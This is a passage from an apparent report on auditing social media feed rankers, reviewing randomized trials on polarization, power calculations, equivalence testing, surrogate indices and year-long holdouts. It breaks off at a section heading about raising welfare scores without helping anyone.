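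The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed it. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the treated users' feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds. After three days without changes, the new rankings ran for seven days. The day after they ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer.

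People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their opponents 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated their opponents 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Either result alone could fairly easily be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain shifts in opposite directions in two separate samples.

The true effects may still be smaller. The researchers used a pilot with 70 people to plan for a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. But the confidence interval in the first experiment implies a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1 degree. With that much noise, a true effect of 2 degrees would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. When the chance of detection is this low, significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect,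 because an estimate has to be large to reach significance.

Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys into the feed. People's anger while scrolling fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by about as much when they saw more. In the survey the day after, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions. The experiment therefore supports claims about how people feel while using the feed, but not about their mood in general.

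Engagement did not change significantly either. But people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, compared with 0.52 per cent in their control group, and liked 5.46 per cent, compared with 4.48 per cent. Differences of that size would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real, but the experiment was too small to establish whether they were. It therefore doesn't prove that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing engagement.

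### Switching X's ranker on and off

Reordering a feed shows what a researcher's ranking can do, but an auditor usually has to judge the platform's own ranking. In 2023, X let people choose between "For you", its ranked feed, and "Following", a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two settings and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

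Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could run two comparisons. They compared people who switched feeds with people who did not, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
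|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.140* | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

The asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5 per cent level. Switching the ranker on made people use X more and moved their policy views to the right, apparently mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching it off did not move those views back. A small sample can't explain this, because the switching-off comparison had three times as many participants. Switching the ranker on moved an index of all the policy questions 0.124 SD in the conservative direction. If switching it off reversed this, the index would have fallen by about as much.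 Instead it rose by 0.017 SD, and the published P value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranker changes whom people follow, so its influence continues after someone turns it off. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched it on.

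Differences between the two starting groups might also explain the asymmetry. People have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on these traits and still found the asymmetry. They could not rule out that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, explained it.

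If the explanation is right, the Meta trial may have found no effect only because the ranker's earlier influence persisted. When the trial gave people a chronological feed in 2020, the ranker had already influenced which friends, pages and groups they followed. To measure how a ranker affects people from the start, a platform could randomly give new users a ranked or chronological feed on the day they join, before either has influenced whom they follow.

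In the paid design, about 89 per cent of the people whose setting the researchers could check were using the one they had been assigned, and 85 per cent of the full sample said they had mostly or always complied. People who switch back make the two groups more alike, which shrinks the estimates. The two settings also differ in content as well as order, because "For you" includes posts from strangers. An auditor examining civic discourse might well report a political shift to the right, but such a shift is not in itself a loss of cohesion or evidence that people on different sides get on worse.

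### Five rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* expanded on the browser-extension method by changing the feeds of American users on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers assigned people to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which had won a competition among research teams. "Prosocial" means designed to improve relations between people. The polarization index combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party.

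| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as reasoning and compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
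| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Reported experience came from Neely-style questions about the previous two weeks, and a negative number means a worse experience. Add News, the ranker that reduced polarization the most, also worsened reported experience the most. But an auditor can't use the table to choose the best of the five rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the study had too few participants to tell them apart.

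Across all five, neither well-being nor support for partisan violence changed. Trust in other people rose by 0.062 SD, or 1.7 points out of 100. The scale printed with the question runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so this finding holds only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis.

The fall in polarization is barely statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.051 to −0.003. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, but this is significant only at the 10 per cent level. About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other.

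The number of outcomes adds to the doubt. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5 per cent level. The simplest correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5 per cent. The published estimate and standard error for polarization imply a P value of about 2.4 per cent, which is above the stricter threshold, while the P value for the worsening of people's experience is below it, at about 0.2 per cent. The estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarization, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five share one control group. If that group happened to be unusually polarized at the end, every ranker would seem to reduce polarization.

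Attrition was severe. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey, although the team had registered an upper limit of 12,000. People left the treatment and control groups at almost the same rate, which is reassuring, but the comparison would still be biased if different kinds of people left each group, for example if those who most disliked the new feeds left the treatment group. The researchers looked for such differences in background and earlier polarization and found none. Still, the results describe only people willing to keep research software on their computers for months.

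The six group sizes in the published paper add up to 9,709, not 9,386. The larger number apparently includes people who kept the extension but never completed the first survey. The difference is small, but an auditor should ask which total each estimate uses.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, where participants' desktop use averaged about three minutes. The main outcomes in the study's advance registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), included total time across the three platforms, which did not change significantly at the 5 per cent level.

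The pooled figures for each platform are also almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, which started a month before the other three. The increase on X may therefore come from those two rankers rather than all five. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day. The study shows that a ranking designed for social aims doesn't have to reduce the time users spend on every platform, but it doesn't show that such rankings generally avoid a reduction.

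### How many people a trial needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the trial. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80 per cent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. A baseline survey reduces the number needed because most differences between people existed before the trial, and researchers can subtract them.

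| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group, no baseline survey | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,750 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 56,500 |

These are the people who answer the final survey, so the trial has to start with many more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* screened about 255,000 people to get 3,739 final answers, at a cost of more than $400,000. It reports that this probably exhausted the American market for survey participants temporarily. At the same rate, two groups of 7,750 would require screening about a million people. Outside researchers therefore can't reliably detect effects this small. A platform has enough users, but it still has to persuade them to answer surveys.

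The standard error for polarization in the Challenge was 0.012 SD. If the true effect was the 0.027 SD that the researchers found, an identical trial would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting it again, so a failed repetition would be weak evidence against the original result.

For an auditor, d should be the smallest effect that counts, which the written claim already specifies. Neither the Challenge nor the paid-switching study on X publicly set such a value in advance. The Challenge's registration left the field for the smallest detectable effect blank, and Gauthier and colleagues based their sample size on their budget. Both studies found effects, but an auditor whose trial finds none will need to show that it could have detected an effect of size d.

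### What a null result can rule out

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a harmful one. If a trial of 200 people finds no change in depression, the most likely explanation is that the sample was too small.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming an effect large enough to matter until the trial shows otherwise. Before the trial, the auditor sets a margin, say 0.05 SD in either direction, within which an effect would be too small to matter. After the trial, the auditor calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the auditor can conclude, with a 5 per cent risk of error, that any average effect is smaller than the margin. If part of the interval lies outside, the trial has not established that the ranking is harmless.

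Applying the test to published null results makes the difference clear. The intervals below are calculated from the studies' estimates and their standard errors or P values.

| Null result | Estimate (SD) | 90% interval | Inside ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being, all five prosocial rankers | −0.003 | −0.034 to 0.028 | Yes |
| News knowledge, all five prosocial rankers | −0.024 | −0.100 to 0.052 | No |
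| Partisanship and polarization, X's ranker switched on | −0.004 | About −0.03 to 0.03 | Yes |
| Low well-being, X's ranker switched on | +0.033 | −0.024 to 0.090 | No |

The prosocial rankers pass on well-being. But X's own ranker could have worsened users' well-being by as much as 0.09 SD without the study detecting it. That is larger than the 0.06 SD improvement in mood from five additional weeks away from Facebook in the deactivation experiment. An auditor who reported that "X's ranker has no effect on well-being" would be claiming much more than the data support.

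The auditor should justify the margin and publish it in advance. A platform would prefer a wide margin because almost any trial would then demonstrate safety. With a margin of 0.10 SD, all four results in the table would pass.

Equivalence bounds account only for chance. They apply to the average user, the period of the trial and the change tested, so they can still miss severe harm to a few people. In the Meta trial that removed untrustworthy sources, the researchers found no effect among the heaviest consumers of such content either, but their estimates for that group were less precise. To conclude that a ranking is safe for vulnerable teenagers, researchers have to recruit enough of them to calculate a separate interval for that group.

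### When everyone's feed changes

Most of these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered among millions. A platform that adopts a new ranking changes everybody's feed, and the effect may be quite different.

Suppose a calmer feed makes a driver 1 point warmer towards cyclists because of what the driver reads. Suppose also that once all drivers have calmer feeds, they post fewer taunts, which makes each of them another 2 points warmer. A trial that changes 1 per cent of drivers' feeds will show a difference of about 1 point. A trial that changes half of the feeds will also show 1 point, because the control group also reads the calmer posts and gains from them. The full effect of 3 points would appear only in a comparison between a town where everyone's feed changed and a town where nobody's did.

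A spillover occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. In the example, spillovers make the trial understate the benefit, and the Challenge researchers expect the same on real platforms. They cite evidence that less polarized users share less polarizing material. They also expect journalists, politicians and other prolific authors to write more constructively once the ranking rewards it. No author will do this for a few thousand readers with a browser extension, so the trial could not test it. Authors might instead learn to phrase their contempt so politely that the classifier misses it, and the benefit would then shrink after the launch.

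Phone use causes a different kind of understatement. The Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, and its extension did not change what they saw on their phones. If the effect grew in proportion to the share of the feed that changed, 0.027 SD at 30 per cent would become 0.09 SD for the whole feed. But Piccardi and colleagues, who told participants to use X only in a browser, found that cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and raising it by 23 per cent changed feelings by similar amounts, which is not a proportional effect. Their intervals are wide enough to allow for some proportionality, but an auditor should not simply multiply a desktop result to get one for phones.

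Randomising whole towns, which claims about a town's cohesion require anyway, also captures spillovers. But it costs statistical power because people in the same town resemble one another, so each additional resident adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. With 200 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is almost 3. Without a baseline survey, detecting 0.027 SD would then take about 64,400 people in each group, or 322 towns. Only a platform could change the feeds of so many whole towns. Even then, drivers in a town with the new ranking would still read posts from towns without it, so the comparison would miss part of the spillover.

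## Estimating slow outcomes from early measurements

Even a trial with enough people can end before a ranking's effects on well-being appear. Companies have the same problem with retention and revenue, so they usually run a short trial and predict the long-run effect from the early results. Auditors can use the same methods, but most evidence that these methods work comes from commercial outcomes.

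### How a surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method that combines two sets of data. One is a new trial, in which researchers know who got which ranking and have early measurements but can't yet observe the long-run outcome. The other is an older dataset that contains the same early measurements and the long-run outcome. It doesn't have to come from an experiment. An auditor interested in well-being after a year would proceed as follows:

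1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts people's well-being after a year from early measurements, such as their satisfaction with the feed after a month, and from traits they already had, such as age.
2. Use the model to fill in a predicted well-being score for each person in the new trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

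If the model is a weighted sum, the calculation simplifies to

predicted long-run effect = b₁ × effect on measurement 1 + b₂ × effect on measurement 2 + …

The weights, b₁ and b₂, come from the older data and the effects from the new trial, so the auditor doesn't have to decide how much a gain in satisfaction is worth compared with a loss of sleep.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a late-1980s randomised trial of a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this effect using only Riverside's early data and the full records of three other places. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, the index predicted 6.1 points. The average effect on employment over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which was a poor forecast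 of the nine-year average because the effect later faded.

The researchers knew that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year result. With two quarters of data, the index predicted 3.3 points, and an evaluator at the time could not have known that this was too low. The test was also easier than predicting well-being would be, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters.

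### The three assumptions

Let T be the ranking a person gets, X the traits they had before the trial, S their early measurements and Y their long-run outcome. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

The first assumption is that nothing confounds the comparison in the new trial:

T ⊥ (S₀, S₁, Y₀, Y₁) | X

S₀ and Y₀ are the values a person would have under the old ranking, and S₁ and Y₁ are the values under the new one. Random assignment guarantees that these values are independent of which ranking the person is assigned.

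The second assumption, surrogacy, is that the ranking affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements:

T ⊥ Y | S, X

If two people in the trial have the same traits and early measurements, knowing which ranking each of them got must not help predict who will be better off in a year.

The third assumption, comparability, is that the relation between early measurements and the long-run outcome is the same in both datasets. If G records which dataset a person belongs to, then

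G ⊥ Y | S, X

A model fitted to adults in 2023 would violate this if satisfaction with a feed meant something different for teenagers in 2026.

Athey and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot test this set of assumptions with the two datasets alone. Checking surrogacy requires data on the ranking, the early measurements and the long-run outcome for the same people, and the method is meant for cases where nobody has all three.

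Surrogacy is especially doubtful for a ranking change. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that many online experiments continue to expose people to the treatment after the early measurements. Two users may be equally satisfied after a month, but if one has the new ranking and the other the old, they will see different posts for the next eleven months. For surrogacy to hold, the early measurements would have to capture all the effects of those later posts.

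A hidden cause of both satisfaction and later well-being can also break surrogacy, even if the ranking acts only through satisfaction. Suppose healthy people are more satisfied with any feed and also feel better a year later. If a new ranking raises everybody's satisfaction, people who reach a given level under it are, on average, less healthy than people who reached that level under the old ranking, and will feel worse a year later. Random assignment in the new trial doesn't solve the problem because the confounding is between the early measurements and the later outcome. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring this kind of confounding leads researchers to overestimate long-run effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a modified method for such cases.

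### A feed that pleases people and costs them sleep

Suppose a new ranking raises satisfaction by 0.05 SD. In the older data, each additional SD of satisfaction adds 0.4 SD to well-being a year later, so the index predicts a gain:

0.4 × 0.05 = +0.02 SD

But people also stay up later with the new feed, and the lost sleep lowers their well-being by 0.03 SD. The true effect is

0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 SD

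The auditor would report an improvement, although the ranking leaves people slightly worse off. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves an early measurement that normally goes with a better outcome, yet it makes the outcome worse.

A larger trial would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 people in each group, and the weight of 0.4 known exactly, the 95 per cent interval around the prediction runs from about 0.009 to 0.031 SD, so the gain looks statistically significant. If the auditor could measure the same people's well-being after a year, the interval would run from about −0.038 to 0.018 SD, which is inconclusive but includes the true effect. The index has the narrower interval because it leaves out everything about later well-being that satisfaction doesn't predict, including the effect of lost sleep.

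The auditor could have avoided the error by measuring sleep. If the ranking cuts sleep by 0.10 SD and each SD of sleep is worth 0.3 SD of later well-being, the index becomes 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.01, which is correct. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measurements for this reason. Their example is an advertiser who learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases, and then applies the rule to clickbait. Also measuring the time people spend on the website after clicking would reduce the error. For a feed, the auditor should list the ways in which a ranking could plausibly affect people and have at least one measurement for each.

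Early measurements will miss some of the routes by which ranking affects the outcome, but the auditor can still state how much those routes might matter. Athey and colleagues show that if the effect the measurements miss is no larger than some amount c, and the other assumptions hold, the prediction is wrong by at most about c. An auditor who predicts an effect of +0.02 SD but can't rule out a missed effect of 0.03 SD in either direction should therefore report a range from −0.01 to +0.05 SD, before allowing for chance.

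### What platforms have learned about predicting the long run

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts were mainly concerned with using one week of engagement data to predict a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users after six months.

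Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, the decision to launch a change or not would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95 per cent of cases. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 1,098 treatment groups and compared predictions after 14 days with outcomes after 63. The predictions had a precision of 79 per cent, so about one in five changes that looked worth launching after 14 days did not after 63.

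When most changes aren't worth launching, the agreement rate can be high even if many of the launched changes are mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 changes look worth launching from the early results. At 79 per cent precision, 21 of those are mistakes. An agreement rate of 95 per cent means 50 errors in total, so the other 29 are good changes that the early results missed. In this example, a company that launched nothing would still make the right decision 89 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for the precision as well as the agreement rate.

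An early measurement can also get an effect's sign right but its size wrong. Workshop participants reported that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, a one-week trial captures only 15 per cent of it, and a three-month trial about 88 per cent. Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users initially rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later fell to 2.5 per cent. If an auditor counts only effects above a minimum size, such changes can reverse the conclusion even if the sign stays the same.

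Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, the short-run value of the outcome itself. For example, a company would predict six-month retention from one-week retention, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It compared 70 metrics across more than 300 Google experiments on a recommender system. The short-run value of the target metric correlated best with its long-run value, but it was the least likely to show a statistically significant effect.

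The simple predictor overstated the long-run effect by more than 80 per cent in the job-training study. The two findings are compatible because platforms mostly judge a predictor by whether it leads to the same launch decision, and the early job-training figure had the right sign. An auditor who needs to know the size of an effect should hold the predictor to a higher standard.

Some outcomes have no usable short-run version. Sigerson and colleagues mention rare events, such as travel bookings. Assaults on cyclists would pose the same problem in an audit, since a trial might not record any in its first month. Even a mood scale can't produce a one-week result if it covers the past four weeks.

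### When early results pointed the wrong way

The workshop participants named three areas where reversals are more common: changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing experiments. The first matters most for ranking audits. The published cases all concern users' activity:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook gave a random group a ranker with fewer quality terms, including those against clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
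| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell at first | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

The Facebook group in the first row is known as the minimal integrity holdout. After one month, anyone judging by activity would have concluded that the quality terms were reducing views on Facebook. An experiment on the search engine Bing suggests why the damage can take so long to appear. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people at first worked harder, refining their searches to complete the same task. They came back less often only as they gradually lost confidence in the results.

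Engagement fell only temporarily on YouTube and in the notification experiment. The recovery doesn't show that users were better off, since watch time might also have recovered because people found other videos just as hard to stop watching.

Participants thought reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because they make better stories. But reversals are also missed, because platforms are especially likely to end experiments that look bad early, so they seldom find out whether a change that lost engagement in the first weeks would have gained it later. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos is the kind of change an impatient team would have cancelled. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, so an auditor shouldn't treat "rare" as a measured rate.

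### Choosing an early measure from past experiments

A platform that has completed many long experiments can check which early effects accompanied which later effects, instead of fitting a surrogate index to observational data. The workshop participants generally preferred this approach. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, a range of observational methods often produced biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

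Learning from past experiments has its own trap, known as correlated measurement error. Suppose that by chance, the treatment group in one trial includes a few more cheerful people than the control group. Their satisfaction after a week will be higher, and so will their well-being after a year, even if the ranking did nothing. In another trial, chance puts the cheerful people in the control group, and both effects come out negative. Over a hundred such trials, early and late effects will correlate even if no ranking ever had any effect. In symbols,

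covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

Platforms can expose the problem by randomly reshuffling who counts as treated in their old data. This makes all true effects zero, so any remaining correlation comes from chance errors.

Sample splitting removes the shared error. The researcher randomly divides each trial's participants into two halves, each with its own treatment and control group, then estimates the early effect from the first half and the late effect from the second. If the first half happens to have too many cheerful people in its treatment group, the same imbalance is no more likely in the second half. The correlation that remains across many trials reflects the rankings' true effects.

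*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) uses 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando to show how much it matters whether the same customers supply both the early signal and the final result. When they did, the standard way of choosing among 69 candidate measures appeared to yield a reward of 0.562 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.249 when different customers supplied the two.

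Provenzano also found that subtracting the shared error can lead a company to choose a worse measure. In his example, measure A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the long-run outcome and a shared error of 1.0, while B has 0.8 and 0.4, so the measured values are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error exactly narrows the gap to 0.2 but leaves the other noise as large as before, so the company is more likely to rank B first by mistake. This happens because the better measure also has the larger shared error, as was generally the case at Zalando.

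An auditor of feeds can't count on that. Contented people may both like their feed and sleep well, even though a ranking that makes the feed more enjoyable keeps people awake. The shared error would then wrongly make satisfaction look like a good early sign of better sleep. Splitting the sample is safer for an auditor who wants to know whether an early measure can be trusted at all.

The best measure also depends on the size of the trial. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-run effect. This equals

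quality = ρ / √(1 + noise / signal)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-run outcome, signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments, and noise is the chance variation within one experiment. Both signal and noise are variances, and noise falls in proportion to the number of people. The figures below are invented.

| Early measure | ρ | Noise / signal in a small trial | Quality in a small trial | Quality with 16 times as many people |
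|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being after a month | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Regret after each session | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the small trial, regret is a better guide than early well-being, although it is much less closely related to long-run well-being. In the large trial, early well-being is clearly better. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, similarly concludes that when Netflix experiments measure both a proxy and the outcome the company cares about, the outcome should get more weight in larger experiments.

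Even a well-chosen measure carries over poorly from one kind of platform change to another. The workshop participants warned that applying an index learned from notification experiments to a ranking experiment could be very misleading, and that an index can go out of date as the experiments themselves change. An index can also fail once teams start optimizing for it. Hartog and colleagues try to reduce the problem by comparing each new trial only with past trials whose effects developed similarly in the first weeks. They used data from 196 experiments at the food-delivery company DoorDash to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. The method doesn't need the surrogacy assumption, because people in the past trials also remained exposed to the treatments, but it needs many completed trials that measured the right long-run outcome.

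### Validation against well-being and cohesion

The platform studies above concern retention, revenue and other business outcomes, and the job-training study concerns employment and earnings. None of them validates an early measure against users' later well-being or social cohesion. Netflix's 95 per cent agreement rate therefore does not show that early satisfaction predicts later well-being.

A company can easily validate a surrogate index for revenue if it is willing to wait. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions from a surrogate index with actual revenue from customers after 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those on actual revenue. The company already recorded every payment, so measuring the outcome cost nothing extra. A platform has no such record of its users' well-being and would have to survey its users again,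 including those who had left, long after the trial began.

Testing whether an index of early measurements predicts long-run effects would also take many trials. Suppose the true long-run effects of different rankings on well-being have a standard deviation of 0.02 SD, and each trial measures its effect with a standard error of the same size. Half of the variation in the measured effects is then noise, so even a perfect index would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured effects. If baseline and final survey answers correlate at 0.8, each trial needs about 1,800 final answers per group to reach that standard error. With 20 trials, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the index could be nearly useless or excellent. With 100 trials, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63, but the platform would need 360,000 final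 answers, compared with the fewer than 4,000 that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge got.

Auditors can check the index with a single long trial by adapting a test that Athey and colleagues used. The auditors predict well-being after a year from the early measurements and prior traits, and check whether adding each person's assigned ranking improves the prediction. If it does, the early measurements have missed something. In the job-training data, the test revealed clear violations when the index used three or fewer quarters of data. In the sleep example, people with the new ranking would be about 0.03 SD worse off than their satisfaction implied. Detecting that gap would take roughly 6,300 people per group with the same baseline survey, so finding nothing in a smaller trial would not validate the index.

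A measure that works on average may still fail for the people an auditor is most worried about. Amudala gives the example of watch time, which might predict retention among new users but fatigue among heavy users. In simulated experiments on a video app's data, he found that the early measure often pointed in different directions for different groups of users, even though it almost always led to the right overall decision. The simulations are weak evidence about real platforms, but they are still a good reason to validate an index separately for teenagers or heavy users before relying on it for them.

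Cohesion is harder to estimate because a surrogate index predicts each person's future from that person's own early measurements, and drivers' satisfaction does not show what happens to cyclists. An auditor would need early measurements from both groups, and past trials in whole towns to learn how those measurements predict later relations between the groups. Users' reported experience can also be a misleading early sign of cohesion. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it got worse while polarization fell.

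For now, an auditor can use a surrogate index to decide which rankings deserve a longer trial. But a claim that a ranking improves well-being after a year requires measurements of people's well-being at that point.

### Holdouts that last a year

In their report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms collect such measurements routinely, through holdouts of at least 12 months. Each year, a platform would freeze the product for a new group and compare that group with its other users on:

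- retention, for example the share of people still using the platform daily after one, six and twelve months
- users' own accounts of good and bad experiences
- broader benefits and harms, such as well-being and conflict

The platform would publish the combined results without having to reveal individual updates, and an independent auditor would check the experiment every year. Moehring and colleagues expect publication to change companies' incentives. A company that knows it must report whether a year of updates left people more satisfied has a reason to care about more than the next quarter's engagement.

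Companies can run holdouts for years. Meta did so with a group that saw no advertisements, and Twitter with a group that had no personalised feeds, and both published results. But holdouts are expensive, because engineers have to maintain an old version of the product alongside the new one, and the company loses whatever the updates would have earned from the people in the group.

The number of survey answers limits how small an effect the holdout can detect. Suppose a platform with 50 million users holds out 1 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of those answer the final survey, giving 10,000 answers. Compared with a much larger sample of other users, and without a baseline survey, the holdout would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.028 SD. If 500 of the answers came from minors, the smallest effect it could reliably detect among them would be about 0.125 SD. Moehring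 and colleagues therefore want platforms to include extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest users.

The survey also has to reach people who leave. If an update drives away the users it makes most miserable, the average well-being of those who remain will rise, and a survey inside the app will record an improvement.

A platform can make its updates look good by neglecting the holdout. The models that predict what people want need regular retraining. If the platform retrains them only for the main product, the holdout's frozen feed will get worse and the updated feed will look better by comparison. The auditor therefore has to inspect both rankers, and also check that the holdout users resemble the rest. The proposal also lets platforms define their own measures of well-being and conflict, so the auditor should judge whether those measures could reveal a serious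 harm.

Even a well-run holdout can't keep the old feed exactly as it was. Engineers may retrain the frozen ranker's models on new behaviour, and people in the holdout read posts by authors who are adapting to the updated ranker. The treatment also changes throughout the year, so the experiment measures the effect of a sequence of changes, as Sigerson and colleagues note. If the platform makes forty changes and well-being falls, the holdout shows that the updates did harm on balance, but not which ones to reverse.

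More fundamentally, the holdout measures only the effect of changes made after the platform froze that group's feed. If engagement ranking was already making people unhappy in January and the platform changes nothing important, both groups will be equally unhappy in December, and the company could present the lack of difference as evidence that its feed is harmless. To audit engagement ranking itself, the platform would have to keep another group on a different ranker for the year. Validating a surrogate index with one holdout a year would also be slow, since collecting 20 comparisons would take two decades.

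Holdouts raise an ethical problem if the updates turn out to help people, and most users never learn that they are in one. It may be unclear at the start whether the updates will help, which is the usual justification for a randomised trial. That justification is much weaker when the company introduces a change specifically to protect people. TikTok reportedly withheld such changes from about a tenth of its users. Facebook's minimal integrity holdout produced some of the best evidence on long-run reversals, but it left people with less protection from clickbait for two years.

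Moehring and colleagues would let platforms give the holdout any change meant specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as one that reduces suicidal thoughts, as long as its purpose is not to increase engagement or revenue. Because both groups get these changes, auditors can't use the holdout to measure whether they work. The exception also doesn't cover harm that becomes apparent only during the year. The auditor and the platform should therefore agree in advance how large a gap in distress between the groups would end the holdout early, and somebody outside the product team should check the results often enough to notice such a gap.

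## Keeping the measure valid once it becomes a target

A company that must publish a welfare score every year has a reason to raise it, and making users better off may not be the cheapest way to do so. Suppose a regulator requires a platform to report the share of users who say their time in the app was well spent and the share of posts in their feeds that a classifier marks as hostile. Both measures may be valid when the regulator adopts them, but either can later improve without any change in users' welfare or in how they treat one another.

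### Raising the score without helping anyone

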